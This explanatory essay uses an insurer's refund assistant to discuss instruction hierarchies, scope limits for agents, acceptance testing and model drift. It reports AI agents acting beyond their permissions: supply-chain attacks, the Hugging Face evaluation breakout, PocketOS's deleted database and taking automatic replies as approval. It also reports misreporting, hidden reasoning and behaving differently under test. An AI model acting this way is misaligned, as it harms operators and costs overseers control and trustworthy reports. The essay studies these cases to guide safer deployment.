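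Anthropic adds an argument about character. In its constitution, it sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefers good judgement to rules, partly because it expects training on one behaviour to affect others. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to behave as if it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. On this view, training a model to obey bad instructions would also make it behave worse in other situations. The objection is that a model's judgement is hard to inspect and may change between versions, and that the operator bears the consequences.

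The disagreement comes down to the empirical question of whether instructions or the model's own judgement go wrong more often in situations nobody foresaw. The hierarchy tests don't answer it because they count siding with the higher rank as success, so a model loses a point even when it departs from an instruction for an excellent reason. Pandey's study records which source won without scoring the choice as right or wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the model's choice was the better one.

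The two positions are closer for the insurer than they sound. Published exceptions are compatible with predictability, because the insurer can copy them into its specification and test them like any other rule. The model will still use judgement beyond those exceptions, and the insurer's main concern should be whether it finds out when that happens.

### Open refusal and silent departure

When an assistant says it can't do something, the customer can phone the insurer, and the insurer can count the refusals. If the assistant silently drops one of two conflicting instructions, the reply looks normal and nobody investigates. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should object openly when it declines a task, and passing off deliberately weaker work as its best is a form of dishonesty.

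Models rarely mention a conflict. A keyword search by Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92% of replies flagged one or hedged. In Pandey's study, 89% of runs disclosed nothing, about 5% mentioned the conflict, and about 6% stopped to ask. Most of this silence need not be concealment, because when a model acted through a tool call, it wrote no accompanying text in 98.8% of cases. The sentence about precedence reduced openness further, with GPT-OSS-20B stopping to ask in 31 runs without it and 11 with it.

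A model can disclose a constraint and still break it. *Cannot, Should Not, Did Anyway* describes two patterns in models that break a constraint. Some comply with the forbidden request at once, while others name the constraint and then answer anyway. Tests that count only refusals miss the second pattern.

The insurer can make the assistant less likely to drop an instruction silently by giving it a place to report conflicts. Each tool call could include a required field for any instruction the assistant has set aside, with "none" as a permitted value. Staff would read every entry that lists an instruction and a sample of the "none" entries, since the assistant can't report an instruction it overlooked. For tests, the insurer can plant conflicts whose right answer it knows and record whether the assistant followed the right source and whether it mentioned the other. The second result is useful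 because a wrong choice is much easier to repair when the assistant mentions it.

### Steerable by whom

Hoscilowicz's distinction between authorised and unauthorised steerability gives the hierarchy its purpose. Operators want a model that responds readily to the people entitled to direct it and hardly at all to anyone else. The entitlement depends on what someone is asking for, as well as on who they are:

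| Request to the insurer's assistant | From the insurer | From a customer | From text in an uploaded document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use simpler words | Authorised | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| Stop discussing travel policies | Authorised | Authorised for her own conversation | Unauthorised |
| Approve a refund of 900 euros | Authorised, through the payment system | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
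| Tell a sincere questioner that it is human | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

A model that becomes more obedient in general improves in some of these cells and gets worse in others. Activation steering shows this. *Who is In Charge?* tested whether steering vectors could strengthen the system prompt against the user. The vectors made models more compliant with whichever instruction the model already seemed to tend to follow, and even vectors in random directions had this effect.

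*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, a method that must be told which text deserves priority. As a model processes a prompt, it stores numbers for each token that determine how much the token contributes to the reply. V-Steer finds the parts of the model where the user's instruction outweighs the system prompt's, then enlarges the stored numbers for the system prompt there and shrinks those for the user's instruction. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt in 4.9% of conflicts without V-Steer and 92.0% with it. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the prompt instead raised the rate to only 31.7%.

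An insurer with an open-weight model could use V-Steer to strengthen its payout rule, but the method strengthens whatever text its user marks. In another test, the researchers reversed it to counter a model's deference to status. The share of replies that followed an instruction attributed to a higher-ranking person, such as a chief executive, over a junior's fell from 42.5% to 15.9%. Anyone who controls the marking can therefore influence which instructions the model follows, so the insurer has to protect that part of its software as carefully as the prompt.

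A model's written reasoning is one kind of output that most people should hope is hard to steer. Developers monitor it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't, and this is useful only as long as the model doesn't tailor its reasoning to the reader. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models largely failed to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, though they could follow similar instructions in their final answers. OpenAI welcomed the result. A model that can't leave a word out of its reasoning when told to would probably also struggle to leave out its plans.

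If the insurer tells the assistant not to repeat customers' medical details in its reasoning, the details may well appear there anyway, so the insurer has to protect any reasoning it stores as carefully as the claim files. The insurer also cannot rely on the reasoning alone to catch bad replies. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, the model reasoned correctly but still gave away the secret code, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have let the reply through.

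## Keeping an agent within its authorised scope

A wrong payment by the insurer's assistant is harder to reverse than a wrong message, which staff can correct by phoning the customer. Suppose a customer cancels her travel policy and asks for the unused premium. The assistant looks up the policy, reads the cancellation terms, works out the amount, calls the payment system and tells her what it has done. If it makes a mistake when it calls the payment system, the money has gone before anyone reads its message.

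The refund limit has to hold through all the steps before the payment, while records and tool results accumulate in the conversation. If the assistant gives the calculation to a second agent, that agent works only from what the first one passes on. An agent whose payment call fails can also try another route, including one that nobody has permitted, whereas a chatbot that can't find an answer writes a poor reply.

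### The refund rule as a scope

An agent's authorised scope consists of the actions, systems and data that it may use for a task. If the agent handles money, the scope should also fix how much it may spend and when it has to stop and ask. The insurer's fifth requirement, no refund above 100 euros without approval, covers the spending and one of the occasions for asking. A fuller version might look like this:

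| Part | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Look up a policy, calculate the unused premium, issue a refund | Cancel a policy, change bank details, offer a goodwill payment |
| Systems | Policy records (reading only) and the refund function of the payment system | Everything else, even if a password for it turns up in a file |
| Data | Records of the customer who has logged in | Other customers' records, fraud investigators' notes |
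| Spending | Up to 100 euros per customer in 30 days, all refunds added together | Any more without an approval code |
| Asking | Larger amounts, an account other than the one that paid, a payment that fails twice | Treating silence or the customer's consent as approval |

The middle column should be a closed list, so that anything missing from it is out of scope. The insurer can't foresee every mistake the model might make, and the examples on the right only help the model and the testers interpret the list.

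Operators who give an agent a tool should specify what the agent may use it for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once gave agents live internet access during a simulated hacking exercise so that they could download software. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could and couldn't use the internet. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network, and that AISI considers the missing instruction a possible contributing cause.

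The scope must also specify what the agent does when it asks a question and nobody answers. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can proceed on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. That is a reasonable default, but it leaves the model to judge which decisions are consequential. The insurer has already made that judgement for refunds and should write it down. Approval should arrive as a code that the payment system checks, because a model can misread a sentence such as "fine, go ahead", and a customer could type the same words.

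When an assistant delegates a task, it should pass on spending limits as carefully as the wording of its instructions. If it has already refunded 40 euros of a 100-euro limit, a second agent should receive a limit of 60. Two agents working at once could each refund that 60, so only the payment system, which processes every refund, can keep the running total.

### Passing once and passing every time

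The best-known test of whether agents keep to a company's policy is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which closely resembles the insurer's case. A model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. It receives a written policy and tools that read and change a database, while another model plays the customer. A program then compares the final database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks.

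A successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), added telephone support, where the customer also has to act, such as by changing a setting on the phone. By early 2026, leading developers were reporting near-perfect scores on those tasks. This suggests that current models handle a clear policy and a cooperative customer well. But checking the final database won't reveal whether an agent opened another customer's record without changing it, so an insurer's own version of the test should also search the tool log for every call outside the scope.

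Average scores also hide inconsistency. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in 90% of attempts, then

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

The agent gets through eight attempts without a failure only about 43% of the time. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

To estimate pass^k for a whole test, the tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages over the tasks:

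pass^k = average of [C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A task with ten successes in ten attempts contributes 1 to the average for k = 8. With nine successes it contributes only 9 ÷ 45 = 0.2, because just nine of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts leave out the failure.

The 43% figure holds only if every task has the same 90% success rate. If an agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. A pass^8 far below the average means that the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same request.

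Vendors sometimes quote a similar-looking figure, pass@k, which is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a pass@8 above 99.99%. This measure suits a programmer who can run eight drafts and keep the one that works, but not an insurer issuing refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is issued.

A busy desk handles many more than eight such requests. If 200 customers a month ask for a refund above the limit and the agent has a 99% chance of handling each request correctly, the chance of a month without a failure is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

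### A rule that nobody could misunderstand

Programmers who use coding agents usually keep their standing rules in a text file that the agent reads at the start of every session. There is plenty of advice about these files, such as keeping them under about 300 lines, but little of it is based on controlled tests. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (May 2026), Damon McMillan tested the advice using a simple rule that every function the agent wrote or changed had to begin with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked whether each function did.

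McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sessions covered five programming tasks and two existing codebases, and produced 16,050 functions. In most sessions, a rules file included a rule asking the agent to put a specific comment in functions. None of the 1,669 functions written without a rules file had the comment, so the rule was the reason wherever it did appear. McMillan then varied the file's length, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

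| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule at the top, a quarter down, halfway, three quarters down, at the bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Without or with a contradicting rule | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, the data favoured no effect. For position and number of files, the data ruled out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

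The task made far more difference. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when building a button, 71.3% when building a new analytics page and 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. The analytics page and the sidebar involved about the same number of functions.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average, enough to reduce a 70% compliance rate to about 69%. Agents that left the comment out typically first did so at the fourth function. On the analytics page, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% over the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in other types stayed high. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so someone needs to repeat the experiment. The pattern would fit Camassa and Shiller's finding that models tend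 to continue earlier disobedience, since each function without the comment gives the agent an example to follow in the next.

For an operator, the most striking result is that agents broke the rule about a third of the time overall, even though obeying it takes only one line. Leaving out the comment has no consequences, and models may well follow a refund limit more reliably, so the same rate won't apply there. But if an operator notices an agent breaking a rule, moving that rule to the top of the file is unlikely to help much. A program that rejects any function without the comment would fix the problem, and it could be written in an afternoon.

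Claude Opus 4.7 added the comment to 82.0% of functions, compared with 54.9% for Opus 4.6 with the same rules file. Opus 4.7 needed a later version of Claude Code that turns reasoning on by default, so the improvement may not come from the model. In 38 of its 150 sessions, Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code, and McMillan's set-up had nobody to answer. Some of the questions might have been worth asking if a programmer had been there.

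### Persistence and restraint

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, for complicated tasks with little human help. According to Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's safety team found in tests that the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

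Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reported that Astra had made progress on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. She described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and making sure that it doesn't do anything unsafe or unauthorised. She said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting.

A failed refund shows why the two aims pull against each other. Suppose the payment system returns an error because the customer has closed her old bank account. The assistant could

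- tell her that the payment failed and stop;
- pass the case to staff with the error message attached;
- send the money to an account number that she types into the chat;
- record the refund as a goodwill payment, which goes through a different system.

Training that rewards a refund agent only for completed refunds makes it more likely to act outside its authorised scope, because out-of-scope actions can also get the money to the customer. If training punishes every overstep, the agent is more likely to give up early, even when a second lookup would have solved the problem.

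The second option is both persistent and restrained, so the trade-off between the two is avoidable. An agent can work hard within its authorised scope and hand over when going further would exceed it. To train for that, the developer needs a grader that checks whether the agent took only permitted routes. A grader that checks only the result rewards the goodwill payment as much as the proper refund. The insurer has the same problem on a small scale and can solve it with the log search described for τ-bench.

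Reporting belongs with scope because the operator often learns of an overstep from the agent's own summary. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's safety documentation, according to which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. At the refund desk, the agent might not mention that a first payment seemed to fail and later went through, so the customer was paid twice. Software should therefore build the record of each refund from the tool log, and staff should use the agent's account only for convenience.

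### Opposite results for the same two models

GPT-6 Astra, the model before 6.1, has the most published evidence on scope, and the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI developed one of its tests in response to an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes outside its limits to complete it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026), Sol did so in 48% of cases without added safeguards, and Astra in none.

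On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

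AISI cautions that all of this happened in a simulation, and that the model may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of this. The testers had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to prevent it. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The results may conflict partly because the tests count different things. AISI counts only completed attacks, so its rates leave out a weaker model's failed attempts. But Astra also carried out more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation.

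OpenAI's test may also overstate how reliably the model stays within its authorised scope. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* describes what seems to be the same test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and placed a second copy of the prize in the software that runs the evaluation. A model that recognises this as a trap, perhaps because it resembles a famous incident, will leave that copy alone whether or not it would respect a boundary elsewhere. The post gives test awareness as a reason to doubt the results, and OpenAI lists it as a limitation.

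A third source of evidence, closer to ordinary office work, is OpenAI's simulated replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, with misbehaviour flagged by severity. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 higher-severity flags for Astra, or one for every 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a script to get around a safeguard on the live system. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower.

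AISI's percentages don't apply directly to an insurer's refund agent, which won't be attacking anyone's software, but the way Astra got past its limits is relevant. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Eastern Eye adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A refund agent could likewise take an automatic "we've received your request" from the insurer's approval desk as approval, which is another reason to use approval codes and closed lists.

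### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database and its backups. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who has a stake in who gets blamed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed both the agent and Railway, the company that hosted the data.

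The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential problem. According to Botcrawl, the agent searched files unrelated to the task and found an API token, a key that lets software send commands to a service. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Gibson notes that the agent had explicit instructions against destructive actions.

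The token had broad permissions, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without a confirmation step. The Tech Outlook reports that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards.

| Step | What permissions could have done | What depended on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The credential fails | Nothing | Reporting the problem instead of looking for a way round it |
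| The agent searches unrelated files | Limit its access to the files for the task | Staying with the task |
| It finds and uses the token | Keep such tokens out of files that agents can read | Not using a key that nobody gave it |
| It orders the deletion | Issue a token that can't delete volumes | Checking what the volume contained |
| Railway deletes the volume | Require a person to confirm, or delay the deletion | Nothing |
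| The backups go too | Store them elsewhere, under another key | Nothing |

A token restricted to staging might not have protected the database, because staging and production shared the volume, according to LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue*. Three old precautions against careless employees would have prevented or reversed the loss. A token without permission to delete, or a requirement that a person confirm the deletion, would have saved the database. Separate backups would have let PocketOS restore it.

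Permissions protect less when an agent's job includes deleting things. If PocketOS had wanted the agent to clear out old staging volumes, the agent would have needed permission to delete them, and choosing the correct volume would have depended on the model. Similarly, the insurer depends on its assistant to decide whether an 80-euro refund is due.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". The press quoted this widely, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A model writes such an account afterwards from the text in its context, and a question that invites an apology is likely to get one. An investigator would learn more from the log of the agent's tool calls.

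### Whether more capable models are harder to control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a general conclusion from failures like these in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It argues that because developers grow their models through automated training instead of designing them part by part, they can only patch symptoms by trial and error when something goes wrong. Its main example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. After the company instructed Grok not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk tried changing the system prompt and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

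MIRI also argues that the problem grows with capability. It cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which was given a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. A weaker model might have stopped there, but o1 gained access to the program hosting the exercise and obtained the answer from it. MIRI adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them, which undermines any evidence offered in reply.

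Some evidence suggests that more capable models are not always harder to control. Astra is far more capable than Sol but received about half as many higher-severity flags. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much better at resisting malicious instructions in documents, and that it keeps to earlier constraints when a user changes direction halfway through a task, which earlier models sometimes failed to do. Hoscilowicz found no sign that larger instruction-trained models were harder to control than smaller ones. The setup a model runs in also matters. Gibson relays OpenAI's statement that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in hacking evaluations fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and system prompt of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

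Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the models, while MIRI's cases are a selection of failures, many from models that developers have since replaced. Neither side's examples show how often current models behave this way in ordinary use. The AISI result supports MIRI's position because the more capable model overstepped more often. So does OpenAI's own finding that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had welcomed its models' poor ability to control their written reasoning.

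The two sides are partly talking about different things. A developer can make a model follow instructions more often without understanding why it sometimes fails, and MIRI's argument is mainly about that lack of understanding. MIRI is more concerned about AI far more capable than people, where one failure could be irreversible and a lower average failure rate would not be very reassuring. The flags in 54,000 coding tasks are almost no evidence about that risk. They are much more informative about a refund desk with a cap of 100 euros, because the insurer can survive an occasional failure and learn from it.

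The insurer's own exposure depends on more than the failure rate:

expected loss = number of tasks × failures per task × average cost of a failure

Going from Sol to Astra roughly halved the second term in OpenAI's simulation. But operators are tempted to give a better model more work and wider permissions. If the insurer lets the agent handle three times as many refunds with the same limit, the insurer's expected loss rises by about 40%, even though the model has become easier to direct. If it also raises the limit to 500 euros, the loss could be several times higher again.

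## Testing before release and after every change

The insurer needs a failure rate to estimate its expected loss, and before launch it can get one only by testing. An acceptance test sets a pass mark in advance that a configured system must meet before it goes into use. A benchmark score helps the insurer choose a model, while the acceptance test covers that model together with the insurer's own prompt, tools and software.

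### The steps of an acceptance test

1. Freeze the configuration: the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, schemas and sampling settings.
2. Draw cases from expected use and, separately, from situations that are rare but costly.
3. Fix the number of trials and the highest number of failures allowed for each requirement.
4. Run the trials, including several runs of some cases.
5. Report each failure rate with an interval.
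6. Decide according to the limits set in step 3.

Developers often sell a model under both a general name, which refers to the newest version, and a dated name, which always refers to the same version. The insurer should use the dated name for both testing and launch. It should also keep the grading guide and any judge model unchanged, because a stricter judge can lower the pass rate by several points even when the assistant hasn't changed.

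The insurer can estimate the overall failure rate in expected use by testing the model on a random sample of real customer questions. Emergencies, invoices with hidden instructions and other costly situations are too rare to appear often in such a sample, so the insurer has to collect or invent them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes searching for more with auditor agents, which change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. The insurer could have a second model play increasingly insistent customers and keep every conversation that produces a promise. It can't calculate a failure rate from these conversations, because the second model was looking for failures.

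Some test tasks should be impossible, so that operators can see what the model does when it can't succeed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack on Hugging Face, had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. The insurer could put its assistant in a similar position by asking it to refund a closed account when the approval desk never replies.

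The insurer needs to set the limits before testing because people who have seen a result tend to find reasons to accept it. Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose an assistant that fails in 1% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing. If the team edits the prompt ten times without changing the failure rate and tests on new cases after each edit, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reusing the same cases is worse, since the team will have fitted the prompt to them. The insurer should record every attempt and keep the acceptance cases away from the people who write the prompt.

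### How much a clean run proves

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

It takes 299 trials without a failure to support the claim that a model fails at most 1% of the time, and 2,995 to support "at most 0.1%". If the true rate were higher than the claimed limit, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that. For a product with a million conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures a year.

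The insurer allows at most one promised payout in 10,000 conversations about claims. Confirming that the model stays within this limit would take 29,956 test conversations with no promised payout. Grading them would take about 5,000 hours if two graders each spent five minutes on every conversation.

A fixed text for claims questions makes the problem more manageable. If at most 1% of claims questions fail to trigger the fixed text, and the assistant makes a promise in at most 1% of those, the combined rate is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Establishing each bound with 97.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence that both hold, and takes 368 trials per bound without a failure. The second test is the weak point because questions that don't trigger the fixed text are likely to be oddly worded, and the insurer won't have many real examples. It can write unusual questions and send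 them straight to the model, but it has to judge how well they represent the real ones.

A test that allows no failures is cheap, but it often rejects good systems. Allowing a few failures takes more trials and makes this less likely:

| Failures allowed | Trials for "at most 1%" | Trials for "at most 0.1%" | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
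| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 99% |

The insurer has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 299 trials but extends the test to 473 when it sees one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

For any other number of failures, a spreadsheet can compute the exact bound with

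BETA.INV(0.95; failures + 1; trials − failures)

Six failures in 628 trials, for example, give an observed rate of just under 1% and an upper bound of 1.9%.

### Related cases and mistaken graders

These bounds assume independent trials. Suppose the insurer writes 30 questions, runs each one ten times and sees no failures. If the assistant nearly always treats a question the same way, the 300 trials contain little more information than 30, and the bound is almost 10% instead of 1%. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same question are no more alike than runs of different questions, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per question,

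effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is a little over 5%. The formula is approximate, and ρ can't be estimated from a test without failures. To be safe, the insurer should count each question once when it estimates a failure rate. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, as pass^k does.

Different questions can also be related. If one employee writes 300 questions in an afternoon, they will share her vocabulary and her idea of what a claim looks like. If a model produces 300 paraphrases from 30 originals, those will be related too. One question from each of 300 real customers is much better evidence.

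Grading errors distort the result in two directions. If the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

People can remove the false alarms by rereading every flagged reply, but they never see the failures the grader missed. If the grader catches only 80% of failures (s = 0.8), a claim of "at most 1%" needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. The insurer can estimate s by mixing replies it knows to be bad into the test. A grader that catches 40 out of 40 could still be missing about 7% of failures, by the same rule as before. Planted failures are probably more obvious than real ones, so the real miss rate may be higher.

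### Why a passed test may not carry over to use

The overall failure rate depends on what customers ask. Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of conversations about water damage and 0.1% of all others. When water damage makes up 5% of conversations, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If that share rises to 40% in the week after a storm, the overall rate rises to nearly 0.9%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The insurer can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of conversations if it has measured the failure rate for each kind separately.

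A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reason about how someone will score them, a habit the company calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave better under observation, as AISI and others have suggested. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference may be partly due to what a model takes the test to be about. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

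The Hugging Face attack shows how a mistaken guess about a test can make behaviour worse. Most of the agents already had the answer that ExploitGym asked for, but some had read the benchmark's published code and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many kept attacking Hugging Face's systems for this reason. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

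Recognising a test can bias a model's result in either direction, so the insurer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin. It can make the test harder to recognise by using realistic policy numbers, ordinary amounts and tool results in the same format as live ones. It should also grade a sample of live conversations by the same rules and compare the rates. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify.

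The software around the model can have a larger effect than either of these. OpenAI ran the July evaluations with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models were capable of. It later built the test that produced the hundredfold drop Gibson relays. According to the technical report, the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT system prompt and harness, which is the software that supplies a model with messages and tools and carries out its tool calls.

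The comparison changes the harness and the prompt together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It also covers only one tendency, in a hacking test. Most importantly, the insurer's assistant uses neither ChatGPT's harness nor ChatGPT's prompt, so the insurer's software might reduce misbehaviour by more or less than ChatGPT's does. The insurer therefore has to test the complete product, including the filters, the approval desk and the limit in the payment system. To test refunds, it needs a copy of the payment system that follows the same rules but has no access to the real accounts.

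### What changes after release

A passed test applies only to the configuration the insurer froze. Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) how much a model can change under the same name. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. Those marks would hardly bother a human reader, but they would break any product that ran the code directly.

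In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. An insurer whose testers dislike something about a model's behaviour but can't name it should postpone the launch until it has a test for the problem.

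The 2026 agent tests show that a new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another. GPT-6 Astra overstepped less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but more in AISI's. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Updates may also become more frequent. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them, and that OpenAI plans to keep up by using automated tests backed by deeper reviews.

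Many changes will come from the insurer itself. In the experiment that Gibson reports, stronger security prompts cut the success rate of single-message attacks to about an eighth of what it had been, so removing a few sentences from a prompt could plausibly do as much harm. OpenAI's technical report warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. At the insurer, one team might shorten the system prompt while another adds a tool for changing addresses. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could let a customer redirect a refund.

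### Remedies and their limits

Version pinning means using a dated version of the model until the insurer chooses to switch. It prevents most unexpected changes, but only until the developer retires that version. Even before then, the developer may change its own rules, filters or serving software while the weights stay the same. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, but then misses improvements such as better resistance to attack.

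To detect unannounced changes, the insurer can send the assistant the same 50 harmless questions every morning and raise an alarm if it refuses four or more. If the assistant normally refuses 2% of such questions, this would cause a false alarm on about 2% of days. If an update raised the refusal rate to 10%, the alarm would go off on about 75% of days, so the insurer would probably know by the second morning. A fault that affects one reply in a thousand would go undetected by this check for months.

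A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that the insurer reruns after every change. The insurer learns most from it by comparing the old and new versions case by case. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the new version fails 12 that the old one passed and passes 2 that the old one failed. The pass rate has fallen by only one percentage point. But if the versions were equally good, each of those 14 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Staff should read all 12 new failures, since they may have a common cause. The set goes out of date because it contains the faults and questions that the insurer already knew about.

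The insurer can add recorded customer conversations to its tests, but the later messages in them respond to the old assistant's replies. OpenAI deals with this by cutting off a real conversation at some point and having different models continue it. For agents, another model simulates the tool results. A mistake in the simulation can reveal that the situation is artificial, which brings back the problem of models recognizing tests.

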